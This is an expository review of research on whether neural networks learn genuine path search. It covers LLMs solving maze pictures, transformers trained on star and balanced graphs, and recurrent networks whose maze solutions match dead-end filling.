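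Eight of the 100 mazes had few or no walls and a straight path, so solving them took little more than reading the picture. With its reasoning switched off, so that it answered without first working through the problem in text, GPT-5.5 solved all eight but only seven of the other 92. Its total rose from 15 to 92 with a low reasoning setting and to 96 with a medium one. Since the pictures were the same, the additional text evidently accounted for most of its success.

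As described earlier, giving the Claude models the correct grid as text separated misreading the maze from failing to search it. Another control used a prompt instructing the models to trace the path by eye, without writing out a grid or searching step by step. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this instruction and 19 of 20 without it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose reasoning was visible, still mapped the maze row by row. GPT-5.4's reasoning was hidden, so its score doesn't show whether it followed the instruction.

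The amount of text is further evidence. GPT-5.5 used 1,096 tokens (word fragments) per solved maze at the low setting, while Gemini 3 Flash used 15,171 and solved far fewer. We can't tell from accuracy alone how much text a model used, or whether it found the route inside the network or by trying possibilities in text. For the models with hidden reasoning, the evidence for search in text is still indirect: token counts, the collapse in performance when reasoning is off, and the resemblance to models whose reasoning can be read.

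The paper presents these results as evidence against human-like visual planning, though it includes no measurements of people solving the mazes. Under the definition used here, trying routes in text and checking them against the maze's connections is still path search, so the study is evidence against the idea that GPT-5.5 relies on a local heuristic. It doesn't establish how much search the network can do in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

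The benchmark also shows why the baselines should include a constant answer. Of the 100 mazes, 28 have no path, so a program that always answered "no path" would solve 28%, more than any model did with reasoning switched off. On ten additional 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 solved four, and the constant answer would have solved three. GPT-5.5's four included all three mazes without a path, so it solved one of the seven that had a path.

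Three of the six failures may be open to question. On these mazes the model gave the correct length of the shortest path, but its route matched none of the stored ones. The benchmark stores at most 50 shortest paths per maze, and a 20×20 maze can have more. The paper calls the three routes wrong, and checking each move against the walls would show whether they are, without relying on the stored list. Of the other three failures, the model ran out of its text allowance on two and wrongly declared the goal unreachable on one.

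## Removing shortcuts from the training graphs: transformers on path-finding tasks

If a shortcut works as well as search on the training data, a network may never learn to search, however carefully a tester scores the mazes. Most experiments on this problem use transformers and abstract graphs instead of grid mazes, because the experimenter can then decide exactly where the forks are and name the nodes at random, so that a node's name is no clue to its position.

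### A graph with one fork

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task with a single decision. Several arms of equal length extend from a central start node, and the goal is the node at the end of one arm. The network reads the connections in shuffled order, followed by the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. Each connection is written with the node nearer the start first.

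One example is a star with two arms, 7 → 3 → 9 → 4 and 7 → 5 → 1 → 8, where the goal is 8. The input might be the pairs 1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 5 1, 3 9, 7 5, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct path is 7, 5, 1, 8. Two pairs begin with 7, so choosing the first step requires tracing back from 8 to 1 and from 1 to 5. Only one pair begins with 5 and only one begins with 1, so the network can then finish the path by finding the pair that begins with the last node it wrote and copying the second node. In the terms used earlier, the lookahead at the start equals the length of an arm, here 3, and the rest of the path is a corridor.

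The usual way of training language models strongly encourages this copying. Under teacher forcing, the network receives the correct answer so far at every position, even if it would have written something else, and training makes the correct next symbol more probable. To learn that 8 comes after 7, 5, 1, the network needs only the pair 1 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

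Once a network has learned to copy, only the first step still provides a training signal about the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this step is very hard to learn from. The network has to chain several lookups to get it right, and one faulty lookup leads to an unrelated node, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a useless one. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, training would have to find one combination among 10,000 with no signal that it was getting closer.

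They trained three networks on 200,000 graphs each: a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, but on new graphs they found the right path about as often as they would have by picking an arm at random. The table gives whole-path accuracy for GPT-2 Large, except in the column where it had to name only the first node. Path length includes the start node.

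| Arms, nodes per path | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | First node only | Without the prefix | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2, 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5, 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10, 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20, 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

On the two-arm star with 20 nodes per path, a model that guesses the first step and copies the other 18 averages 97.4% step accuracy, so this measure would have hidden the failure almost completely.

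### What the controls showed

To test whether the networks were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first node and let the network continue. A network still using the goal might follow that arm less consistently or jump to the correct one. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks instead followed the supplied arm to its end in at least 95.9% of cases, whether or not it led to the goal. This shows that they produced the later steps by copying, but not that copying caused their failure at the first step.

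Another relevant control in the table, training without the prefix, replaces the answer so far with identical dummy symbols, so the network has nothing to copy from and must produce every node from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved three of the five kinds of star almost perfectly, including the first step, where it had previously done no better than a guess. On the five-arm star, it learned to predict later nodes before earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backward from the goal. But the method often made training too hard. Mamba learned none of the stars, and the small transformer learned only the smallest.

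Reversing the path helped far more reliably. Whole-path accuracy in that column is close to 100%, with the same graphs and architecture as before. However, every node has only one connection leading into it, so a network that writes the path from goal to start never meets a fork and can copy all the way using the corridor rule. The scores are therefore not evidence of search, but they do show that the network could represent the necessary lookups and that training could find them one at a time.

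When the network was trained to predict only the first node, it had no later steps to copy, yet its accuracy stayed at chance. So the copied steps were not just hiding a signal that the network could otherwise have used. Bachmann and Nagarajan take this as support for their account, in which the later steps could have taught the network about the route if copying had not made them too easy. But the result is also consistent with the first step being hard for reasons unrelated to copying.

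The fork-free mazes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, described earlier, also required only one decision, and their network got it right more than half the time. But each of the network's symbols stood for a fixed grid cell, so it could learn that an exit pointing toward the goal is more often right. Also, a start at the end of the corridor has only one exit. Star graphs with random node names rule out both explanations for the network's success.

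### Other ways to make the star learnable

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) repeated the experiment with two million graphs and 11 training runs in each setting. No run learned to write the path forward, but all learned to write it in reverse. He then changed one part of the task at a time to look for other causes of the difficulty.

Shuffling the connections was one suspected cause of failure. When Frydenlund shuffled whole arms but kept each arm's connections in order, and put the start and goal before the graph, every run succeeded with two, three, four and five arms. But Frydenlund pointed out that this format allows a positional solution. The first node of an arm always sits the same distance before its last node in the text, so the network can find the goal in the list and count back to the arm's first node. Moving the start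 and goal to the front while still shuffling individual connections did not help.

Overfitting was another possible cause of failure. With random names, a network almost never sees the same graph with two different goals, so it can memorise accidental links between the goal and other nodes. Frydenlund added copies of each training graph with a different goal. This often stopped the ordinary transformer from overfitting, but it still didn't solve the task. A larger transformer, in which every position can draw on every other, including later ones, and which learns by filling in hidden parts of the path, solved the task in all 11 runs with two, three and five arms, and in ten of 11 with four. Some runs of another design succeeded even with teacher forcing, so teacher forcing by itself does not make the task unlearnable.

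The ordinary transformer's turn came a year later. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, found several changes that each let it learn small stars:

- hiding or replacing part of the correct prefix during training;
- training it to rank nodes further along the path as well as the next one;
- training on certain branching trees and testing on stars;
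- naming any node on the arm as the goal, instead of always the last;
- mixing arms of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the copying shortcut fully available, which is a serious problem for the view that the shortcut must be removed before a network can learn to search. Frydenlund's explanation is that all five changes give the network easier versions of the same problem. In the star above, a goal of 5 requires no tracing back, a goal of 1 requires one lookup, and a goal of 8 requires two. A network that has learned to do one lookup now gets credit for it, so it no longer has to learn the whole chain of lookups at once.

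None of the methods scaled well, even within a range of two to five arms and five to 15 nodes per path. The results also depended heavily on the setup. Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training and drew the names from a smaller set than Bachmann and Nagarajan had. With settings closer to theirs, naming any node as the goal worked in only three of 20 runs. Other researchers had earlier tried the same change and found no benefit, perhaps because they did few runs and were unlucky.

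One of the training failures Frydenlund reports may be more informative than the successes. He had the network list each arm's first node with its last before writing the path, and only four of 80 runs learned the task. The networks could identify the first and last nodes, which only requires counting connections, and could put them in order, but they couldn't match each first node to its last. Matching them involves no choice, because the network already has one end of an arm and only has to follow it to the other. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing the arm, not planning. Failure on star graphs is therefore not enough to show that a transformer cannot plan, because it may be unable to chain connections within a single pass even when no decision depends on them.

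The amount of training data also matters. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, showed that ordinary next-token transformers can learn the star task from a steady supply of new graphs if they are also trained to predict the graph description. The number of graphs they needed rose steeply with the size of the star, and some runs failed even after the maximum of 50 million graphs. Diffusion models, which start with blanks and can fill them in any order, needed far fewer graphs.

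Trainin and colleagues found that the diffusion models filled in the blanks from the goal back to the start. To test whether this explained their advantage, they gave both kinds of network three altered tasks. In the first, the path was reversed. In the second, the networks had to predict only the choice at the fork, so the diffusion models couldn't use the rest of the path as intermediate steps. In the third, the prompt already contained the right choice. Both kinds needed similar amounts of data on these tasks, so the advantage came from being able to work backward, which turned the original task into a series of single lookups.

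Star graphs allow this because they branch in only one direction. When Trainin and colleagues used graphs with forks at both ends, the diffusion model began in the unambiguous middle of the path and worked outward. A graph meant to require search should therefore branch in both directions along the whole route. Otherwise, a network that can predict nodes in any order will start where only one continuation is possible.

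### Predicting several steps at once

Multi-token prediction is a related method that keeps the correct prefix but trains the network to predict more than the next symbol. Extra output layers, used only in training, predict the symbols two, three or more places ahead from the same prefix. In tests, the network still writes a path one node at a time.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, compared the two kinds of training on two-arm stars with five nodes per path. With ordinary training, the network stayed at 50% accuracy no matter how many graphs they used. Training it to predict one extra node brought it to 100% with half a million graphs.

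This might only mean that the extra predictions disable copying, so Huang and colleagues built a task that never allowed copying. They replaced the star with a binary tree, in which the path forks at every intermediate node as well as at the start. Knowing the previous node now leaves two candidates for the next step. On a four-step path with two options at each step, a model that guesses gets the whole path right one time in 16, or one in eight if it recognises the goal when it reaches a neighbouring node.

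On the trees, ordinary training began to work, and it improved with more data and larger networks. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network. Huang and colleagues conclude that multi-token prediction must do more than block the shortcut.

That conclusion seems right, but the trees are a weaker test of why ordinary training fails on stars. Replacing a star with a tree removes the shortcut but also adds easier versions of the problem, because after each correct step the network faces the same kind of choice closer to the goal. By Frydenlund's account, these easier versions alone could explain why the network started to learn under ordinary training. To separate the two explanations, one could train on trees but score only the first step, which would keep the forks but remove the training on the easier versions.

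Huang and colleagues also proposed a mechanism, based on a simplified two-layer transformer and a star with two arms and three nodes per path, where the only unknown is the node between start and goal. When the network must also predict the goal two places ahead, the first layer gets a direct training signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer can then find the node that leads to it. They proved that training reaches this solution when the layers learn one after the other. In ordinary training, the first layer's only signal comes through a still-untrained second layer, and they proved that this signal initially pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal.

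The proof covers a case that needs very little search, since the missing node is the one written before the goal in the list of connections. Bachmann and Nagarajan had named paths of this length as an exception that ordinary training might learn easily. The evidence for longer paths is experimental. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer transformer on stars with five arms and five nodes per path.

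### Controlling the lookahead

Star graphs have a fixed lookahead, but they are so regular that a network can learn other shortcuts. Random graphs are more varied, but their lookahead is usually only 1 or 2. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* compares training on each of these with training on graphs built to avoid both problems. All three kinds of graph are directed and have random node names, and the network has to output only the next node on a path to the goal. Any next node from which the goal can be reached counts as correct, even if it isn't on the route in the answer key.

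The first kind of graph, called naive, comes from an ordinary random procedure. The nodes are arranged in a line, and each receives connections from one to four earlier nodes, most often just one. The start and goal are random nodes with a path between them. In a sample of ten million such graphs with 41 nodes, lookaheads were rarely much above 2, and lookaheads above 6 were extremely unlikely. Training on more of these graphs hardly helps, because almost all the added examples are easy too.

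The second kind is the star, with varying numbers and lengths of arms.

The third kind, called balanced, starts from a chosen lookahead L, drawn evenly from the allowed range. The procedure is worth following, since each part closes off a particular shortcut:

1. It makes a chain of L steps from the start to the goal.
2. It adds at least one other chain from the start, with L or L + 1 steps. If the wrong branches were shorter, a network could reject them by noticing that they end early.
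3. It adds a chain that leads into the start. Otherwise the start would be the only node with nothing leading into it.
4. It adds further nodes with random connections in and out, favouring nodes that already have many. Otherwise nearly every node would have exactly one connection leading in, and anything unusual about a node's count could become a clue.
5. It shuffles the names.

The same approach would also apply to grid mazes, where wrong branches are often short dead ends. A maze generator could keep only mazes in which the wrong exits from the start lead as far as the right one. Adding loops to the mazes used to train recurrent networks also changes which rules succeed, as the next section describes.

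The network in the main experiment was tiny, with six layers and 16 numbers per position in its internal state. It trained on 883 million examples rather than making repeated passes over a fixed set. The answer is a single node, so the network has no correct prefix to copy from, and every position can draw on every other. This makes the experiment a much more favourable version of the first-node-only control, in which GPT-2 Large stayed at chance after training on 200,000 star graphs of one fixed shape.

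The training graphs made a large difference:

| Trained on | Tested on naive graphs | Tested on balanced graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive graphs | Poor at larger lookaheads | Poor at larger lookaheads |
| Stars | Weaker than on balanced graphs | Reasonable |
| Balanced graphs, lookahead up to 20 | Near perfect | Near perfect |

The network trained on naive graphs did badly even at a lookahead of 5, which occurred in its training but too rarely to matter. Testing it only on more naive graphs could easily have missed this, since hardly any of them would have needed that much lookahead. The star-trained network's weakness on naive graphs is more surprising, because most of them have small lookaheads and should have been easy by that measure. But in a star, no node has more than one connection leading in, and a rule that relies on this fails when paths merge. Lookahead therefore measures only one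 kind of difficulty, and a test set also needs variety in how its graphs are connected.

The paper also trained a network on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. It could handle lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing larger. This limit came from the training graphs rather than the architecture, since six layers were evidently enough for a lookahead of 20. The paper attributes the limit to the network merging sets of reachable nodes inefficiently. Merging could double the reach at every layer, but training on lookaheads of at most 12 doesn't reward the network for using each layer fully.

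### Larger graphs and larger networks

The right training graphs can teach a small transformer to search, but *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that this rarely worked when the graphs were larger. With eight layers, 236 million training examples and 14 runs per maximum graph size, the share of runs that learned even their training graphs fell almost to zero as that size increased. The network that stopped at a lookahead of 14 had learned a search procedure with a limited range, whereas most networks trained on the larger graphs never learned the procedure.

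Larger networks did not solve the problem. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they were quicker to reach an early plateau, where the loss stops improving for a while. But a network's size had no clear relation to how much training it needed to get past the plateau and find the solution. The results were similar for left-to-right transformers with a more modern way of encoding position, and for a version of the task written in sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus".

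Letting the network search step by step helped only in part. In one version, the network was given the nodes visited so far and had to predict the next move of a depth-first search. A three-layer network could learn this at every graph size tested, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. Larger networks needed fewer examples, though not less computation overall. Another version split each step into choosing a visited node with an unexplored neighbour and then naming that neighbour, but it was also harder to learn on larger graphs.

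The paper concludes that simply making transformers larger will not give them robust search abilities. The evidence is good for small networks trained from scratch on this task but much weaker as a forecast about large language models, and the paper allows that much larger models, graded training or repeated layers might change the result. GPT-5.5's success on the maze pictures doesn't contradict the finding about single passes, but it suggests that a transformer can get around the difficulty by writing out its search.

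### Training graphs beyond the network's reach

The balanced graphs keep easy cases from dominating the training data. Ye and colleagues found that cases that are too hard can also teach a network the wrong rule. They proved that a transformer with L layers is limited to graphs with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ steps, where the diameter is the longest shortest path between any two connected nodes. For two layers the limit is nine steps, which is the diameter of a ten-node chain, so it could not explain why their two-layer transformers failed on separate ten-node chains.

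In their explanation, the network cannot follow the path between two connected nodes that are too far apart, but training still penalises it for answering "not connected". It can lower the penalty by using a feature that correlates with being connected, and in these graphs a node's degree (the number of edges it has) works well. The training graphs had 20 nodes, with a probability of 0.08 for each possible edge, so a node had about 1.5 edges on average. Such graphs tend to have one large connected part and some small fragments. Two nodes with many edges are both likely to be in the large part, so guessing that they are connected is usually right.

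The rule fails on the test graphs. In two separate chains, every inner node has two connections, so the number of connections doesn't show which chain a node is in. In two separate cliques, where every node connects directly to all others in its own group, all the nodes have many connections, so the rule wrongly treats the two groups as connected.

Ye and colleagues showed how the two strategies can coexist in one network. If renaming the nodes changes only the names in the answer, and the weights are non-negative, each layer's weights split into two parts. One part passes information only along connections, and repeating it over the layers traces longer and longer paths. The other part sums information over all the nodes, regardless of which nodes are connected, so it can only produce summaries such as degrees.

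Early in training both parts grow, because both help with easy pairs. Later, disconnected graphs weaken the degree part, because it treats nodes in separate pieces as connected. Connected graphs that exceed the limit strengthen it, because the path-tracing part cannot reach far enough to give the right answer. The strategy the model ends up using depends on which of these two effects is stronger.

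To test this, Ye and colleagues removed the graphs whose diameter was too large for the model and retrained the same standard two-layer transformer only on random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It now generalised to the separate chains and also to the separate cliques, so two layers were enough.

Training graphs can also be too easy. Ye and colleagues capped the diameter of the training graphs at 2, 3 and 4 in a one-layer version, where the limit is 3. The network trained with a cap of 2 handled chains of length two but not three, and the one with a cap of 4 struggled with both. A cap of 3 gave the best overall result. A small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm as long as the path-tracing part kept roughly 90% of the weight.

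Ye and colleagues report that deeper transformers trained on the unrestricted graphs also failed on the chains and cliques, which is harder to reconcile with this account. A 20-node graph can't have a diameter above 19, so every such graph is within the three-layer limit of 27, and adding layers should have removed the pressure toward the degree rule. Ye and colleagues suggest that a network also needs training graphs close to its limit, as the one-layer experiment indicates. If they are right, knowing that all the training graphs are within a network's limit is not enough to predict that it will learn to trace paths.

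Their advice is compatible with the balanced graphs, because a training set can spread the difficulty evenly and stop where the network's reach ends. If each layer can double the reach, six layers could in principle cover 64 steps, far more than the balanced graphs' maximum lookahead of 20. The connectivity test needs a small change for mazes, because every cell in a perfect maze is connected to every other, so a network that always answered "connected" would be right every time. A useful version would close the start cell and ask which of its neighbours can still reach the goal.

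### When the training text includes the wrong turns

The tasks so far all require a network to work out the right exit before it writes anything. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, study a format without this requirement, in which the network writes a complete depth-first search, including dead ends and the steps back out of them. For the star at the beginning of this section, a correct answer could be 7, 3, 9, 4, 9, 3, 7, 5, 1, 8.

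The new format changes how useful copying is, because moving to any unvisited neighbour at the fork is now a correct step. If that step leads to the wrong arm, the network can come back. Teacher forcing, which trains the network on the correct prefix, encourages a local rule that also solves the problem: go to an unvisited neighbour if there is one, otherwise go back.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that two layers can carry out this rule on any directed graph, with an internal state that grows only slightly faster than the number of nodes. In their construction, the first layer links each node in the text to the one before it. In the second layer, one component adds up the current node's neighbours and subtracts those already visited. Another adds a weaker preference for the node the search came from, so the search steps back only when there is nowhere new to go. On densely connected graphs, a single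 layer would need an internal state that grows with the square of the number of nodes.

They also proved that training can find this solution. Their training data consist of one chosen graph shape with the nodes renamed in every possible way, and the trained network works on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, the network eventually chose a valid move at all 64,325 test points, taken from 300 random graphs. The proofs have been checked in Lean, a proof-checking language.

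This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that depth-first search becomes harder to learn as graphs grow, because the conditions are very different. Ma and Sojoudi showed that training can reach a good solution when the first layer is fixed in advance and only the second layer's attention is trained, from starting values chosen to suit the analysis. The earlier experiments trained every layer from random starting values on random graphs, and how training could get from there to the same solution remains unknown.

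For deeper networks, Ma and Sojoudi describe how to add real lookahead to the search. With k layers, where k is at least 3, a transformer can prefer a neighbour that leads to the goal whenever the goal is within

1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

steps of the current node. That is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 33 for eight. These numbers say what suitable weights can achieve and are not upper limits. The six-layer network trained on balanced graphs already coped with a lookahead of 20. Nor did Ma and Sojoudi prove that training would find the deeper construction.

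An easy way to test whether a network that writes out its search also looks ahead is to measure how often its first move is correct. On a two-arm star graph, a plain depth-first search enters the wrong arm half the time, so a network that looks ahead should choose the correct arm more than half the time. How often the network reaches the goal can't show this, because a depth-first search always gets there eventually if a path exists.

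## Changing the test mazes in more ways than size: recurrent networks

Recurrent maze networks can repeat their computation, so they avoid the one-pass limits of transformers. Several groups trained such networks on small mazes and found that they solved much larger ones when allowed more repetitions. The groups took this as a sign that the networks had learned an algorithm, but their tests changed only the size of the mazes. The same networks began to fail when a later study also moved the start and added loops.

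### Larger mazes and more iterations

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained recurrent networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares (5×5 cells) and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13 squares (7×7 cells). One iteration is one pass through the repeated four-layer block. The baseline was a feed-forward network with the same layers but separate weights for each, which cannot run for longer than it did in training.

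Both kinds of network solved over 97% of new 9×9 mazes. On the 13×13 mazes, with both at a depth of 44 layers, the recurrent networks solved 29.7% and the feed-forward networks 22.5%. The recurrent networks could also run for more iterations than they were trained with. Those trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes after 20 iterations and over 70% after 25.

Extra iterations also let information travel farther across the picture, which might explain the improvement even if the networks hadn't learned an algorithm. As a partial check, Schwarzschild and colleagues spread each layer's patch over a wider area, so that information could travel farther without extra layers. At 36 layers, this helped both kinds of network but helped the recurrent ones more, raising their accuracy from 23.0% to 50.5%, compared with 17.7% to 26.5% for the feed-forward networks.

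The argument that these networks learn an algorithm rests on an analogy with ordinary programs, which handle a larger input by running the same instructions for longer. A network that solves larger mazes by applying the same weights more times seems to do the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues posed this as a question rather than a conclusion. Unlike a good program, their networks could lose a correct answer by running longer. In one example they show, the output was correct at the seventh iteration and wrong again by the ninth. They therefore scored each network on its output at the iteration where it was most confident.

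### Networks that keep the answer once they have it

Bansal and colleagues called this problem overthinking and made two changes to fix it. They gave the block a fresh copy of the maze at every iteration, and they trained the network with a method they call progressive loss. In this method, the network first runs for a random number of iterations, and training then adjusts its weights so that a further random number of iterations produces the solution. A step that helps only on the fifth iteration, for instance, is of little use under this training, because the iterations being trained may start at any point in the run.

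These networks also trained on 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 iterations. Networks with both changes solved 97% of 59×59 mazes on average, while those without progressive loss solved 83%. Networks that did not receive fresh copies of the maze failed, as did feed-forward networks. Accuracy also stayed level with further iterations. Bansal and colleagues tested 100 mazes of size 201×201 and reported that 74% were solved after 2,000 iterations. Twenty of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven.

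Two of their tests made a change after the network had solved the maze. One moved the goal two steps closer to the start, and the network corrected its answer within a few iterations. This is an easy test, since the new answer is the old path without its last two steps. The other test replaced the network's activations with those from a different maze while keeping the original maze as input. The network returned to the original maze's solution, which shows that it was not merely preserving a stored answer.

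An experiment in the same paper's appendix shows that networks that solve moderately larger mazes than those they were trained on can still fail on much larger ones. At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues tried a training penalty that grew with each iteration, to encourage quick solutions. The resulting networks solved over 99% of their training mazes and 93.8% of 33×33 mazes, but none of the 59×59 mazes.

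Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, looked for the property that makes extra iterations useful. They studied equilibrium models, which aim for activations that another pass through the block would leave unchanged:

z* = f(x, z*)

where x is the maze, f is the repeated block and z* is the final set of activations. They call a network path independent if its activations settle into the same behaviour on a given maze wherever they start. Repeatedly replacing a number n with (n + 1)/2, for example, always leads toward 1. Repeatedly adding 1 gives a result that depends on the starting number and on how many steps one takes.

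To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on a maze, then ran it on the same maze again, starting from its final activations on a different maze. They scored how similar the two results were in direction, with a maximum of 1. On 13×13 mazes, a path-independent network scored 1.00 and solved all 500 test mazes, while a path-dependent one scored 0.32 and solved 87.1%. When they started the networks from the most harmful activations they could find, the path-independent network still solved every maze, while the path-dependent one solved none.

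Across many networks, a higher path-independence score went with better results on larger mazes, but this evidence is only a correlation. To test for cause and effect, Anil and colleagues used a simpler task, in which a network reads a string of bits and reports after each one whether the number of ones so far is odd. Starting some training runs from random activations raised both path independence and accuracy, and penalizing path independence lowered both. Path independence means only that a network settles reliably, so a perfectly path-independent network can still settle on a wrong answer every time.

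### Three changes to the mazes

Knutson and colleagues tested the best network from each of these two studies, without retraining it, on mazes changed in three ways. They call Bansal and colleagues' network DT-Net and Anil and colleagues' network PI-Net. Each has about 780,000 weights. Both were trained on the same 9×9 mazes, which had no loops and always started in a dead end. Earlier tests had kept these two features, so nobody knew whether the networks relied on them.

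Knutson and colleagues counted any valid path of minimal length as correct.

| Test mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Larger, up to 99×99 | 1.00 at every size, with 3,000 iterations | Nearly perfect up to 59×59, then lower |
| 9×9, start may have several neighbours | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| 9×9, with loops | Falls rapidly as loops are added | Nearly identical to DT-Net |

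No local heuristic comes close to the networks' results on larger mazes. A solver that guessed at forks would get a path with 20 two-way forks right about once in a million mazes. There were 100 mazes at each size, so a failure rate of up to about 3% could have gone unnoticed. More iterations helped or did no harm, although PI-Net's accuracy could not improve further after 1,000. Both networks therefore do path search on these mazes, but how they do it remains an open question.

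DT-Net failed on 28% of mazes when the start could be any cell except the goal and its immediate neighbours. Nothing else changed, and the mazes were still perfect, so each had one correct path. Some starts in this test were still dead ends, and DT-Net had solved every maze of that kind, so its failure rate on starts with several neighbours must have been above 28%.

The failure rate stayed roughly constant as the mazes grew, but it rose with the number of neighbours the start position had. Knutson and colleagues found no other pattern. Some wrong answers were off by one or two pixels, and others lacked long stretches of the path. Running the network for longer did not help.

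Adding loops to the mazes reduced accuracy the most. Both networks quickly became inaccurate as percolation, the chance of opening each remaining wall, rose above zero. DT-Net's output had stopped changing by 30 iterations.

### The comparison with dead-end filling

When DT-Net solved mazes with loops incorrectly, its answers contained both the path and the loops, which is the result dead-end filling would give.

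It is possible to calculate how often filling should fail. Every wall opened in a perfect maze creates a loop, and filling can remove neither the loop nor a corridor that connects it to the path. It therefore gets the maze right only if no wall was opened. A maze of g × g cells has (g − 1)² walls that could open, so with percolation p

accuracy of filling = (1 − p)^((g − 1)²)

For a 9×9 maze, g is 5 and there are 16 such walls. Filling should solve 85% of these mazes at a percolation of 0.01, 19% at 0.1 and 3% at 0.2. A 49×49 maze has 576 such walls, so filling should solve only 0.3% of mazes even at 0.01. DT-Net's performance declines rapidly, as one would expect from filling. Extra iterations don't help, which is also expected because filling changes nothing more once the dead ends are gone.

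A similar success rate would be weak evidence by itself, since many methods fail on loops. Knutson and colleagues therefore ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes and percolations and checked whether DT-Net's output was identical, including on mazes where filling was wrong. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the 143,000 mazes.

Most of the evidence in this comparison comes from the mazes with loops, because all correct methods agree on perfect mazes, which have none. On a maze with loops, breadth-first search would return a single route and disagree with filling every time. A method that marks every cell on some route from start to goal would be harder to distinguish from filling. Both would keep a loop in the middle of the path, but only filling would keep one at the end of a side corridor. Many of the larger mazes probably had loops at the ends of side corridors, so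 this method should also have disagreed with filling often.

PI-Net trained on the same mazes but seldom matched filling exactly, so a network can solve these mazes without agreeing closely with filling. PI-Net's answers usually resembled those of filling, but with pieces of the marked corridors missing. Knutson and colleagues suggest that it learned a less accurate version of the same method. An exact-match score cannot support that suggestion, because an answer with two missing pixels scores the same as one that has nothing in common with filling. The share of squares on which the two agree would be more informative.

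The remaining mismatch between DT-Net and dead-end filling concerns the start. Dead-end filling never fills the start, however many neighbours it has, so it solves every perfect maze. Agreement with filling on those mazes is therefore the same as accuracy, and DT-Net's was only 72% on 9×9 mazes with unrestricted starts. The evidence that DT-Net emulates filling holds for mazes whose start is in a dead end.

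### Matching the steps as well as the answers

The stronger claim is that DT-Net's intermediate steps also match those of dead-end filling. Its final answers cannot settle this, because filling gives the same result whatever order it deletes dead ends in. Knutson and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Schwarzschild and others, *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms*, as providing "some evidence" of such a match.

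*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work done in February 2023 at FAR AI, an AI safety research organisation, describes how such a network's output changes from step to step. The researcher trained a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on 9×9 mazes, gave it one 33×33 maze and plotted its output at each of 40 iterations. The post interprets the pictures as two kinds of paint spreading through the corridors, negative paint from the dead ends and positive paint from the start and goal. At a junction, the paint stops until all but one of the corridors have been filled. The junction then becomes negative if all the paint that has reached it is negative, and positive otherwise.

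The researcher learned only afterwards that maze-solving programs already use dead-end filling. *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes a recurrent network trained on maze pictures that seems to follow the same rule at each step. These descriptions fit dead-end filling much better than a search that spreads outward from the start. But the post's account comes from looking at one maze, and a picture of shrinking corridors can easily fit more than one procedure.

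A numerical test would be stronger. If filling removes all current dead ends at once, each cell off the path should disappear in a specific round. An experimenter could compare that round with the iteration at which the cell goes dark in the network's output. The cell's distance from the start would be a good negative control, since it should predict the timing much less well.

The positive paint also matters because textbook filling only removes cells, whereas in the post's version the start marks the corridor leading out of it as part of the path. This was always correct in the training mazes, where the start was in a dead end and had only one way out. If the start had two exits in a perfect maze, only one would lead to the goal, but positive paint would enter both. In the branch that doesn't lead to the goal, it would meet the negative paint coming the other way.

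A network that worked like this would match filling on mazes with a dead-end start and could go wrong when the start had more than one exit, as DT-Net did. This is a conjecture, and it does not obviously explain answers that were missing long stretches of the correct path. If it is right, many of the wrongly marked squares should lie in the useless branches beside the start, which anyone with the network could check.

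The post's researcher had been looking for networks that plan, as examples of learned optimizers. The post accepts that this network is technically a learned optimizer, because it can connect any two points in a loop-free maze, but concludes that its range of possible goals is too narrow for it to be very informative about more capable optimizers.

### Training on mazes with loops

The obvious remedy for the failures on loops is to put loops in the training mazes. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9×9 mazes with different percolations. They replaced PI-Net with a simpler equilibrium model, IT-Net, because PI-Net's training code was hard to adapt. Their baseline was a 30-layer feed-forward network with about ten times as many weights as IT-Net.

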